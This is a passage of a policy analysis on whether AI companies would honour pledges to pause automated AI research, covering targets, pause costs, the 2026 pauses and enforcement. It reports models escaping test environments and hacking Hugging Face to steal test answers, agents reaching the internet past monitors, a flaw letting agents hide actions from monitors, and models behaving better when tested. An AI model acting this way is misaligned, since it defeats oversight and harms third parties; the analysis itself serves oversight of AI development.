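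Google DeepMind has been less specific. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became its head in August, told the Financial Times in late November that recursive self-improvement was speeding up development of its Gemini models (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). He gave no figure for the effect (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026). He also credited investments and decisions from six or seven months earlier (Xataka, *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*).

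In 2025 Google introduced AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms. It made one piece of code used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by only about 1%, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. The effect may be much larger today. Kavukcuoglu's long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He called being at the frontier "priority zero", as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, but said Google would keep human oversight.

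Anthropic described its plans most openly to investors. In a video for its roadshow, the round of presentations before a share sale, co-founder Tom Brown talked about "compute multipliers", which are discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with fewer chips. Willison (2026) transcribed the video. If *C* is the physical computing capacity and each *m* is a multiplier, then

$$\text{effective compute}=C\times m_1\times m_2\times\cdots$$

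One fourfold multiplier lets 100 units of computing do the work of 400, and a second raises that to 1,600. Brown expected that as Anthropic approached recursive self-improvement, Claude would find multipliers "entirely by itself", and their number would grow faster and faster.

Anthropic told investors on 10 November, the day its roadshow began, that it had met its AI research threshold. It had filed its prospectus two weeks earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the prospectus's business plan. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

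### Comparing the targets with the thresholds

The table lists each aim next to the condition that triggers the company's pledge. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on the frameworks in force in December 2025.

| Company | Stated aim | What triggers the pledge | Target against threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision by March 2028 | Critical level: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Too loose to tell |
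| Google DeepMind | AGI, with AI speeding up the work on Gemini | A model that has been used to speed up AI development substantially | Too loose to tell; possibly reached already |
| Anthropic | Claude finding compute multipliers by itself | Models that could replace all its researchers, or doubled progress | At or above; Anthropic says it has met the threshold |
| Meta and xAI | Not compared | No AI research threshold | No pledge to conflict with |

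OpenAI's first goal, an AI research intern, looks much like the assistant described at the company's High level. That level requires only security controls, so OpenAI could build the intern and continue without pausing.

It is harder to tell whether the second goal would meet the definition of Critical. An automated researcher no better than an ordinary human colleague would not be the "superhuman research-scientist agent" in that definition. But OpenAI could run thousands of copies day and night, and might speed up its research fivefold that way. To do so, it could leave no more than 20% of the work at the old speed, even if the rest took no time.

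Researchers at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A system that chose its own questions would take over some of that work, but experiments would still need time and chips. OpenAI might therefore have its automated researcher for years before reaching the Critical threshold, or it might reach the threshold first. The company could remove much of the doubt by publishing how fast it expects its research to progress in March 2028.

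A company can also plan to cross its own threshold without planning to break its pledge. OpenAI promised to halt at the Critical level if its safeguards were inadequate, so its target conflicts with its pledge only if the capability arrives before the safeguards. There is reason to fear that it will, since OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety work will keep pace. It has also set a target month for the automated researcher but not for the safeguards.

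For Google DeepMind, the answer depends on the word "substantially". A 1% saving in training time would surely not count, while doubling the pace would have met the example in the company's earlier framework. Kavukcuoglu's statement falls between "some effect" and "a large effect", and Google could resolve the ambiguity by giving a number.

The tension is clearest at Anthropic, which presents fully automated AI research to investors as its next advantage. When it released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's first call to pace the frontier, it said publicly that the call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research. It also said that today's safeguards would not be enough for those models, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

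This is not a breach, because Anthropic's duty to delay applies only while it has a significant lead. But Brown told investors that compute multipliers give the company an edge that rivals find hard to copy. If self-improvement works as he expects, it could create such a lead. Anthropic would then have to delay, giving up some of its advantage soon after gaining it.

Anthropic has tried to limit other people's research of this kind. In June 2026 it built hidden limits into Claude Fable 5 that made the model less useful for developing frontier language models, citing the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development. Willison reports that it retreated after researchers protested. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued that a company worried about self-improvement should do the reverse and bar itself from using the best model for frontier research while letting everyone else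 use it. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use that model to build a better one.

### The money at stake

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports another $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, which Mowshowitz calls a slowdown.

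New models drive this growth. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describe a draft prospectus in which Anthropic said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, who could leave if Anthropic paused and a rival released something better.

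The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic has signed agreements for about $475 billion of computing over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. About $252 billion of this is for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Anthropic must pay it "regardless of actual usage". Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will receive about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity is running, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its finances and make defaults more likely, because its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed.

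A rough calculation shows what a pause might cost. Let *R* be quarterly revenue and *g* its growth per quarter. If a pause keeps revenue flat for *n* quarters, the company forgoes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}R\left[(1+g)^k-1\right]$$

The table starts from Anthropic's $16.8 billion.

| Length of the pause | Revenue forgone at 20% growth per quarter | At 45% growth per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3 billion | $8 billion |
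| 6 months | $11 billion | $26 billion |
| 12 months | $41 billion | $118 billion |

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a pause of three or even six months. A year would be far harder if it had expected to keep growing by 45% a quarter, though few companies could sustain that rate. The cost rises much faster than the length of the pause. At 45% quarterly growth, a one-year pause would cost about four and a half times as much as a six-month one.

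These figures are only a guide. Revenue might keep rising for a while if Anthropic had finished models waiting for release, or fall if customers left. The company might also lose less cash than sales because it would spend less, although fixed contracts would limit those savings.

Anthropic's shareholders have paid for growth. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November in an $81 billion share offering, according to Tech Trenches. Before the listing, its owners hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, Dagens PS reports. That revenue would be about three times the annualized rate for the third quarter. Shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay to its next model made headlines, but this may not show that investors tolerate short delays, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

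Google has other income, but its investors are also nervous. Its parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, and lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day over fears about that plan, according to Xataka. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. By late September, Altman had signalled that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, the Los Angeles Times reported. Staying private at least spares OpenAI the pressure of a daily share price.

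### What Anthropic told investors about delays

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned that a model used to build its successors might pass on to them flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

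In the draft that Wang and Soni describe, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain, but said it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI.

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The criticism is fair, but warning investors about the cost of delays doesn't mean Anthropic plans to avoid them. Companies routinely list risks before they sell shares. The warning may even make a pause easier, because shareholders who bought after reading it could hardly complain that Anthropic had hidden the possibility.

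Those shareholders also couldn't vote to end a pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published in the newsletter itbb before the filing became public, argued that the filing's pages on governance would show how much Anthropic's case for pausing was worth. Mowshowitz found that the founders together control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders could therefore stop training against the market's wishes, but outsiders couldn't vote to make them stop. Investors could still sell, which would reduce the value of employees' shares and make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

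### The companies' reply

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". There is some evidence that AI helps in this way. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, a number he called typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

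But automation also speeds up the capabilities research that creates the danger. If it doubles the pace of both safety and capabilities research, a company does the same amount of safety work between one generation of models and the next as it did before, in half the time. The amount increases only if automation speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, or if the company moves resources from capabilities to safety.

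Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. This may understate the effort, since some safety work needs few chips. Anthropic has since said it is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to alignment, security and related projects. The shift is still small, at about 2% of a staff of 5,300.

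OpenAI also says that useful automated research does not commit it to rapid self-improvement, and that it will slow or stop if it finds the risk unacceptable. It did pause some training in the summer, but the pauses did not make it miss its September goal, and it kept March 2028 as the date for its next goal. Nobody has yet seen OpenAI choose between a research target and a safeguard that would make it miss the target.

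The companies also defend their plans by saying that staying in the lead gives them influence. Karnofsky argued that a company at the frontier is best placed to propose ending the race, and Anthropic presented its listing as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A leading company probably does have more say over standards than one that has fallen behind. But this argument justifies continuing at every level of capability, including those at which the company promised to stop. For it to support a pause pledge, the company would have to say when it would risk its position to get the standards it wants.

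### Plans that leave room for a stop

A company that can't cancel its computing contracts can still pause automated research, because it can use the chips to serve customers or do safety work, but how it uses them matters a great deal. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI studied fell by another 59.2%, while other models received 17.2% more. OpenAI says this increase offset about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that total computing power across the workloads fell by only about 2%.

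OpenAI was restricting one model, not trying to stop AI research, so this was not a failed pause. But it shows where the chips go when a company has no other plan for them. A pledge to pause automated research would be more believable if the company listed in advance which work would get the spare capacity, and an evaluator could check the allocation against that list.

A developer could also pay a cloud provider for the right to postpone deliveries or resell capacity during a safety halt. If Anthropic paid an extra 1% on its SpaceXAI bill for this right, it would spend about $31 million a month. The right would make a halt less expensive, and buying it would be evidence that the developer intended to keep its pledge, since a company that never meant to stop would have little reason to buy it. Contracts that require payment regardless of usage make a halt more expensive and the pledge less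 credible, although a company with plenty of cash can keep paying for a time.

Budgets are easier to change than contracts. Directors could ask each year whether the company could still pay its debts if it released no new frontier model for six or 12 months, and publish the answer. They could also keep a cash reserve to cover such a pause. Anthropic has enough cash today to cover a pause of several months, but it has promised much of that money to its suppliers.

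The simplest change would be for OpenAI to rewrite its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could promise one by that date or when outside evaluators accept the safeguards, whichever comes later. Employees, investors and suppliers would then know that the date might move, and would have less reason to plan around it.

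## What companies did when pausing was costly

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed work several times in 2026, sometimes for weeks. Neither is known to have done so because a model had reached the company's AI research threshold, so the pauses are only indirect evidence of whether a company would keep a promise to stop automated research. They do show why the companies stopped, what the companies gave up and how much outsiders could see.

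### The pauses of 2026

Several of the pauses followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, identifies them as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

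The table lists the main pauses. Several affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated reason | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's general release of Mythos | Releases of other Claude models | About four months | Too dangerous for the public | That customers could not get it |
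| July to August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Some research jobs, under new controls | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Nothing beyond OpenAI's account |
| From 7 August | OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Astra work that met the rules | Many jobs still paused on 18 August | Astra might be Critical for hacking | Nothing beyond OpenAI's account |
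| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Start date not given | Need for safer training environments and more evidence of alignment | Nothing beyond OpenAI's account |
| August | Anthropic's riskier reinforcement-learning environments and outside hacking tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | Improving alignment and security | Nothing beyond Anthropic's account |
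| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Tests of its defences by AI agents | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access | Nothing beyond OpenAI's account |
| From 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal use not addressed | No end date given | Risk of unauthorised behaviour | That customers could not get it |
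| Announced 30 November | Anthropic's general release of some frontier models | Updates to Fable and Mythos, released on 9 November | Until its defences against misuse improve | Those defences were not good enough | That customers could not get them |
| November to January 2027 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment | A disclosure in the prospectus, but no original schedule |

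OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. Right after the breach, it had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure and did not say which day the two-week pause began.

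Anthropic announced its August pause in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier it had disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Press accounts differ on which releases Anthropic paused in its 30 November announcement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause covered only some frontier models. The narrower account fits better, since Anthropic had released two updated models three weeks earlier. The six-week delay applied to training the next model, although some headlines called it a pause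 in release. Anthropic had not begun pretraining that model, so it had nothing to release yet.

The table leaves out delays that the American government imposed. In early summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to put off the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, Nolan reports. These delays don't show whether the companies keep promises, but they are some evidence of what a pause costs. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly in the third quarter, even though the company had gone a few weeks without its best models. It might have lost more customers if the government had not held back OpenAI too.

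### What made them stop

Only the restrictions on Astra clearly follow from a published pledge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. The same concern contributed to the hold on OpenAI's largest training run, but OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment than the framework required.

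Incidents led to the two-week pause and the 11-day pause at OpenAI, and probably to Anthropic's pause in August. The companies could see that something was wrong without consulting a safety framework. These cases show that companies will pause after an embarrassing failure, but a pledge about automated research is supposed to make them pause before one.

The other pauses were new decisions. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. Amodei described Anthropic's pretraining delay as a recent decision to "require a higher standard of alignment and security" for the next generation of models. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about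 one, had caused the delay.

Anthropic does not appear to have delayed pretraining because of its AI research threshold. It disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, before it told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, and Amodei's explanation of the delay does not mention the threshold. The RSP would also have required a delay only if Anthropic had a significant lead, and Amodei was describing a close race.

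A decision to pause reflects well on the people who made it when nothing obliged them to stop. But they can reverse it just as freely, and rivals cannot rely on it when making their own plans. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes of pace a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

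### Astra and the promise to halt

Astra is the closest thing to a test of OpenAI's promise about automated research, because the framework requires the same halt, and safeguards at the same stages, when a model reaches the Critical level for hacking.

A model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

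OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level, and said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra.

Four days later, on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. In the same post, it judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The rollout began on 3 September.

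Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, when a Critical rating became a serious possibility, OpenAI only partly complied, because some development continued throughout. OpenAI could argue that work under the new controls already had the required safeguards. If the duty began only with the formal rating, it never led OpenAI to halt any work, because OpenAI announced the rating and the adequate safeguards together.

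This sequence is a loophole even if OpenAI did not use it deliberately. A company can treat a model as possibly Critical while it builds safeguards and confirm the rating only once they are ready, so it never has a model officially rated both Critical and unsafe. To close the loophole, the framework could require the halt to start as soon as the company can no longer rule out the Critical level, and list the work that may continue.

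OpenAI deserves some credit for acting 25 days before it was sure of the rating. A company trying to avoid its commitment could have kept testing until it had to admit the rating. The rating also made Astra a worse product for some customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security, and that OpenAI limited access to the strongest hacking features.

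OpenAI published some of the evidence behind its verdict on the safeguards. In tests designed to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had further filters behind the model for the roughly one in 12 requests that Astra didn't refuse. In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

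A score of zero is encouraging, but its strength as evidence depends on the number of tests. After 100 clean tests, a true failure rate of 3% would still be plausible, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time. A company running millions of tasks would see many failures even at a far lower rate. Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested.

OpenAI used outside testers, but its post doesn't cite any outside conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. The same leaders who wanted to release Astra decided when it was safe to release, and they would also make that decision for a model that was Critical for self-improvement.

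OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August because new security requirements were in place for its training environment, but later events cast doubt on that part of its judgement. Twenty-three days later it had to stop training again, after a different research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. In tests during that pause, AI agents escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

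The September failure shows that OpenAI had overestimated the security of its research environment, which a pause in automated research would depend on. Astra's safeguards for customers were separate, so the failure does not show that they were inadequate.

### Was the Critical level already met in July?

Some outside safety experts thought OpenAI should have halted earlier because, according to Nolan, they believed the Hugging Face breach might already have met the definition of Critical. By the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. In September the company called Astra the first model it was placing at that level, which implies that it had not rated the models involved in the breach as Critical.

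One successful break-in could hardly satisfy the condition about many well-defended systems. The other condition is a closer match, because the models carried out a multi-step attack and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. But the attack also relied on stolen credentials, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the strategy was new or the target well defended. The critics' claim is plausible, but the breach alone does not prove it.

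A Critical rating in July might have made little difference for the prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it, which is stricter than halting its development. The rating would have mattered more for other models, because it would have given outsiders a published standard for judging the return to training. Without it, OpenAI could end its two-week pause under its own new rules, which it was still writing.

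### Who could see the pauses

Outsiders can easily check that a company has not released a model, but they cannot tell why. A company may call a delay cautious when the model was not ready. Even when a company does withhold a model out of caution, outsiders may still get access to it. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had called too dangerous for the public, on the day Anthropic announced it.

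Pauses in training are much harder to check. OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know on 1 October.

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their access helped them find problems but did not let them confirm the fixes.

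Incidents can also stay hidden. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Until then, the public could not have asked whether Google should pause because of it.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's delay. One suggested that the company might have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Amodei's statement was so public that an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were fake. The legal risk of a false prospectus is a better reason to believe him. But a real delay can still set a company back very little, and Anthropic does not say in the prospectus what it would otherwise have done with the six weeks.

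An evaluator inside Anthropic could find out whether the delay was expensive by comparing the company's computing plans from before the decision with how it actually used its chips. If Anthropic had reserved the chips for pretraining in November but then used them for safety work, the delay was expensive. If it had already planned to use them for later training stages until January, the delay was not.

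### How much the pauses cost

As calculated earlier, Anthropic's six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead if rivals kept going at normal speed. That assumes Anthropic makes no progress in the meantime, but its smaller-scale research continues. Let *d* be the length of a pause and *a* the share of normal progress that continues. The company then loses

$$d(1-a)$$

of its lead. If half of Anthropic's progress continues, a six-week delay costs it three weeks.

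How far a pause sets a company back also depends on whether its rivals have been delayed. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that OpenAI had lost roughly as much time to its own safety problems. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, so if each company lost every day of its pauses, Anthropic's 42-day delay would set it back only 17 days relative to OpenAI. Anthropic's August pause would increase that figure, and OpenAI's hold on its largest run would reduce it. These figures are rough, but they suggest that Anthropic chose to wait at a time when it would fall behind relatively little.

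Anthropic seems to have given up more by holding back Mythos for four months. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It certainly gave up sales. But a model that is not for sale can still help its developer's researchers, so the delay may have hurt Anthropic's research less than its revenue. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that the company would pause automated research than its length suggests.

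Customers hardly noticed the pretraining delay, because Anthropic kept releasing new models and a model that starts pretraining in January would not go on sale for some time. Any sacrifice will show up in 2027. Scripps News reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches, but he was describing models that Anthropic had already trained.

The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that by 30 November Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. The 100 or more employees now following them are a small share of the company's staff, but they come from the teams that build its models, so losing them could slow new models disproportionately.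 Unlike a delay, the transfers have no end date.

### The day the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November. They closed at $106.45, up $14.57 (15.9%) from the previous close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With the company worth around $1.3 trillion, the rise added roughly $180 billion to $210 billion to its value. On the earlier estimates, a three-month pause would cost it between $3 billion and $8 billion in revenue.

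It would be easy to conclude that the market paid Anthropic to pause, and that the pause was therefore no sacrifice. But several other things could have moved the price:

- MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, Tech Trenches reports, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. More than half of the day's gain came after the opening.
- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Nolan says Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown, but investors might have bought on the chance that they were true.
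- The shares had fallen a long way since the company's first day of trading, when it was worth $2 trillion, so some investors may simply have thought them cheap.

Investors had also known for five weeks that Anthropic was delaying pretraining by more than a month. They learned from the announcement that the delay would last at least six weeks, which is not much longer. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what they thought the delay would cost.

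An act is a costly signal if the company expects it to be expensive when making the decision. Anthropic decided before its shares were trading and could not have counted on the rise in their price. The next delay will be harder to interpret because, if executives come to believe that investors reward such announcements, even a company with no intention of stopping would have a reason to make them.

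### What a short pause says about a long one

A six-week delay should change an outsider's opinion only a little, because a company that planned to break its pledge later might also pause for six weeks to earn trust. Suppose that a company which would keep its pledge at the AI research threshold has a probability *a* of making such a delay beforehand, and that a company which would break it has a probability *b*. If *h* is the outsider's initial confidence that the company will keep its pledge, seeing the delay raises this to

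$$\frac{ha}{ha+(1-h)b}$$

With made-up values of 0.9 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*, an outsider who began at 50% should move to 60%. Both kinds of company would be much less likely to pause for a year. If those probabilities were 0.5 and 0.05, the same outsider should move to 91%.

Afterimage, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, argued that faking a pause now would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for very little, and so did not expect Amodei to do it unless superintelligence were only a few months away. This makes the November delay more believable, but it makes the pledge less believable because the pledge is supposed to apply near that point.

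Engineering work was also enough to end the pauses of 2026. OpenAI isolated its networks, extended its monitoring and repaired the flaws it found, and each of its pauses in training ended within weeks. METR expected that safeguards for AI that could automate AI research would need major scientific advances. Nobody could set a date for resuming training if it depended on such advances, and neither company has yet stopped training without expecting to resume soon.

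Amodei has made a promise that would cover such a case. He wrote on 30 November that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not depend on what rivals do, but it includes no test for when to stop. Mowshowitz also sees no explanation of why Amodei expects he would recognise the danger and then stop.

RogerDearnaley's defence of Anthropic shows why a company might not pause. Suppose, he wrote, that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should carry on even if its own chance fell to 65%, since that still beats 60%. A company that judges safety by comparison with its rivals would stop only when it thought it was no safer than they are, however dangerous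 its own models had become.

The comparison changes if stopping might persuade the others to stop as well. Suppose a pause by everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and let *q* be the probability that a lone pause brings this about. Stopping is then the better choice if

$$0.95q+0.60(1-q)>0.80$$

which requires *q* to be above about 57%. If Anthropic's own chance of success fell to 65%, a *q* of about 14% would be enough. Anthropic could make Amodei's promise easier to believe by publishing its own estimates of these numbers, and saying how low the first would have to fall before it stopped.

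## Whether reputation, staff and regulators enforce the pledges

Amodei has promised to stop if he decides that AI can't be built safely, which leaves the decision to him. Other people can still deter a company from breaking its word if they would notice the breach and could make the company lose more than it gains by going ahead. The earlier estimate that a three-month pause would mean $3 billion to $8 billion in forgone revenue for Anthropic gives a rough idea of that gain.

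### What Anthropic lost by dropping its promise

Anthropic openly dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, so critics did not have to uncover a hidden breach. If reputation enforces pledges, the company should have lost money, customers or recruits in the following months.

Investors do not seem to have minded that Anthropic no longer promises to pause. In May they valued the company at $965 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In November it raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Companies that sell chips or computing would lose business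 in a long pause, so they had little reason to punish Anthropic for dropping the promise.

Anthropic also kept gaining customers. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that by the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year. But growth this fast could hide a loss. If the broken promise had cost Anthropic a twentieth of its third-quarter revenue, growth over the second quarter would have been 53% without that loss instead of 45%, and nobody outside the company could have told the difference. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on unpopular models, Fable's data-retention problems and competition from Astra.

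A dispute with the Pentagon that same month makes the comparison even harder. After Anthropic publicly refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic says its position cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). The dispute may also have won the company admirers, which would have masked any damage from the dropped promise.

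The effect on recruitment is unknown. Thomas said the RSP had helped attract staff, but Anthropic has not published how many candidates turned down offers before and after February.

Reputation works well when the people a company lets down can stop buying from it, as diners do when a restaurant gives them food poisoning. But a company that buys Claude to write software gets the same software whether or not Anthropic would pause, and the danger falls mostly on people who aren't customers.

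Those people can protest. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the MisAnthropic Statement, which attacked Anthropic's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Beff Jezos, a prominent voice of a movement that wants faster technological progress, also signed, so the signatories probably did not all want a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared the same day. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed eight days earlier. The statement came too late to affect the price much, but critics had been making similar complaints since February.

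IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that the shares dipped below the offer price before the market opened on 24 November. Axios had published warnings from inside Anthropic and OpenAI that morning, but investors were also taking in bad news about Nvidia from the day before. By 30 November the shares were well above the offer price again.

Investors may punish caution. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in September after leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown.

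### What staff can see and do

Employees are better placed than customers to notice a broken pledge, because they know which model is training and what it is working on. They can also hurt the company by leaving. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Staff who wanted a pause would be in a weaker position, because building models for a rival would defeat their purpose.

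In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause".

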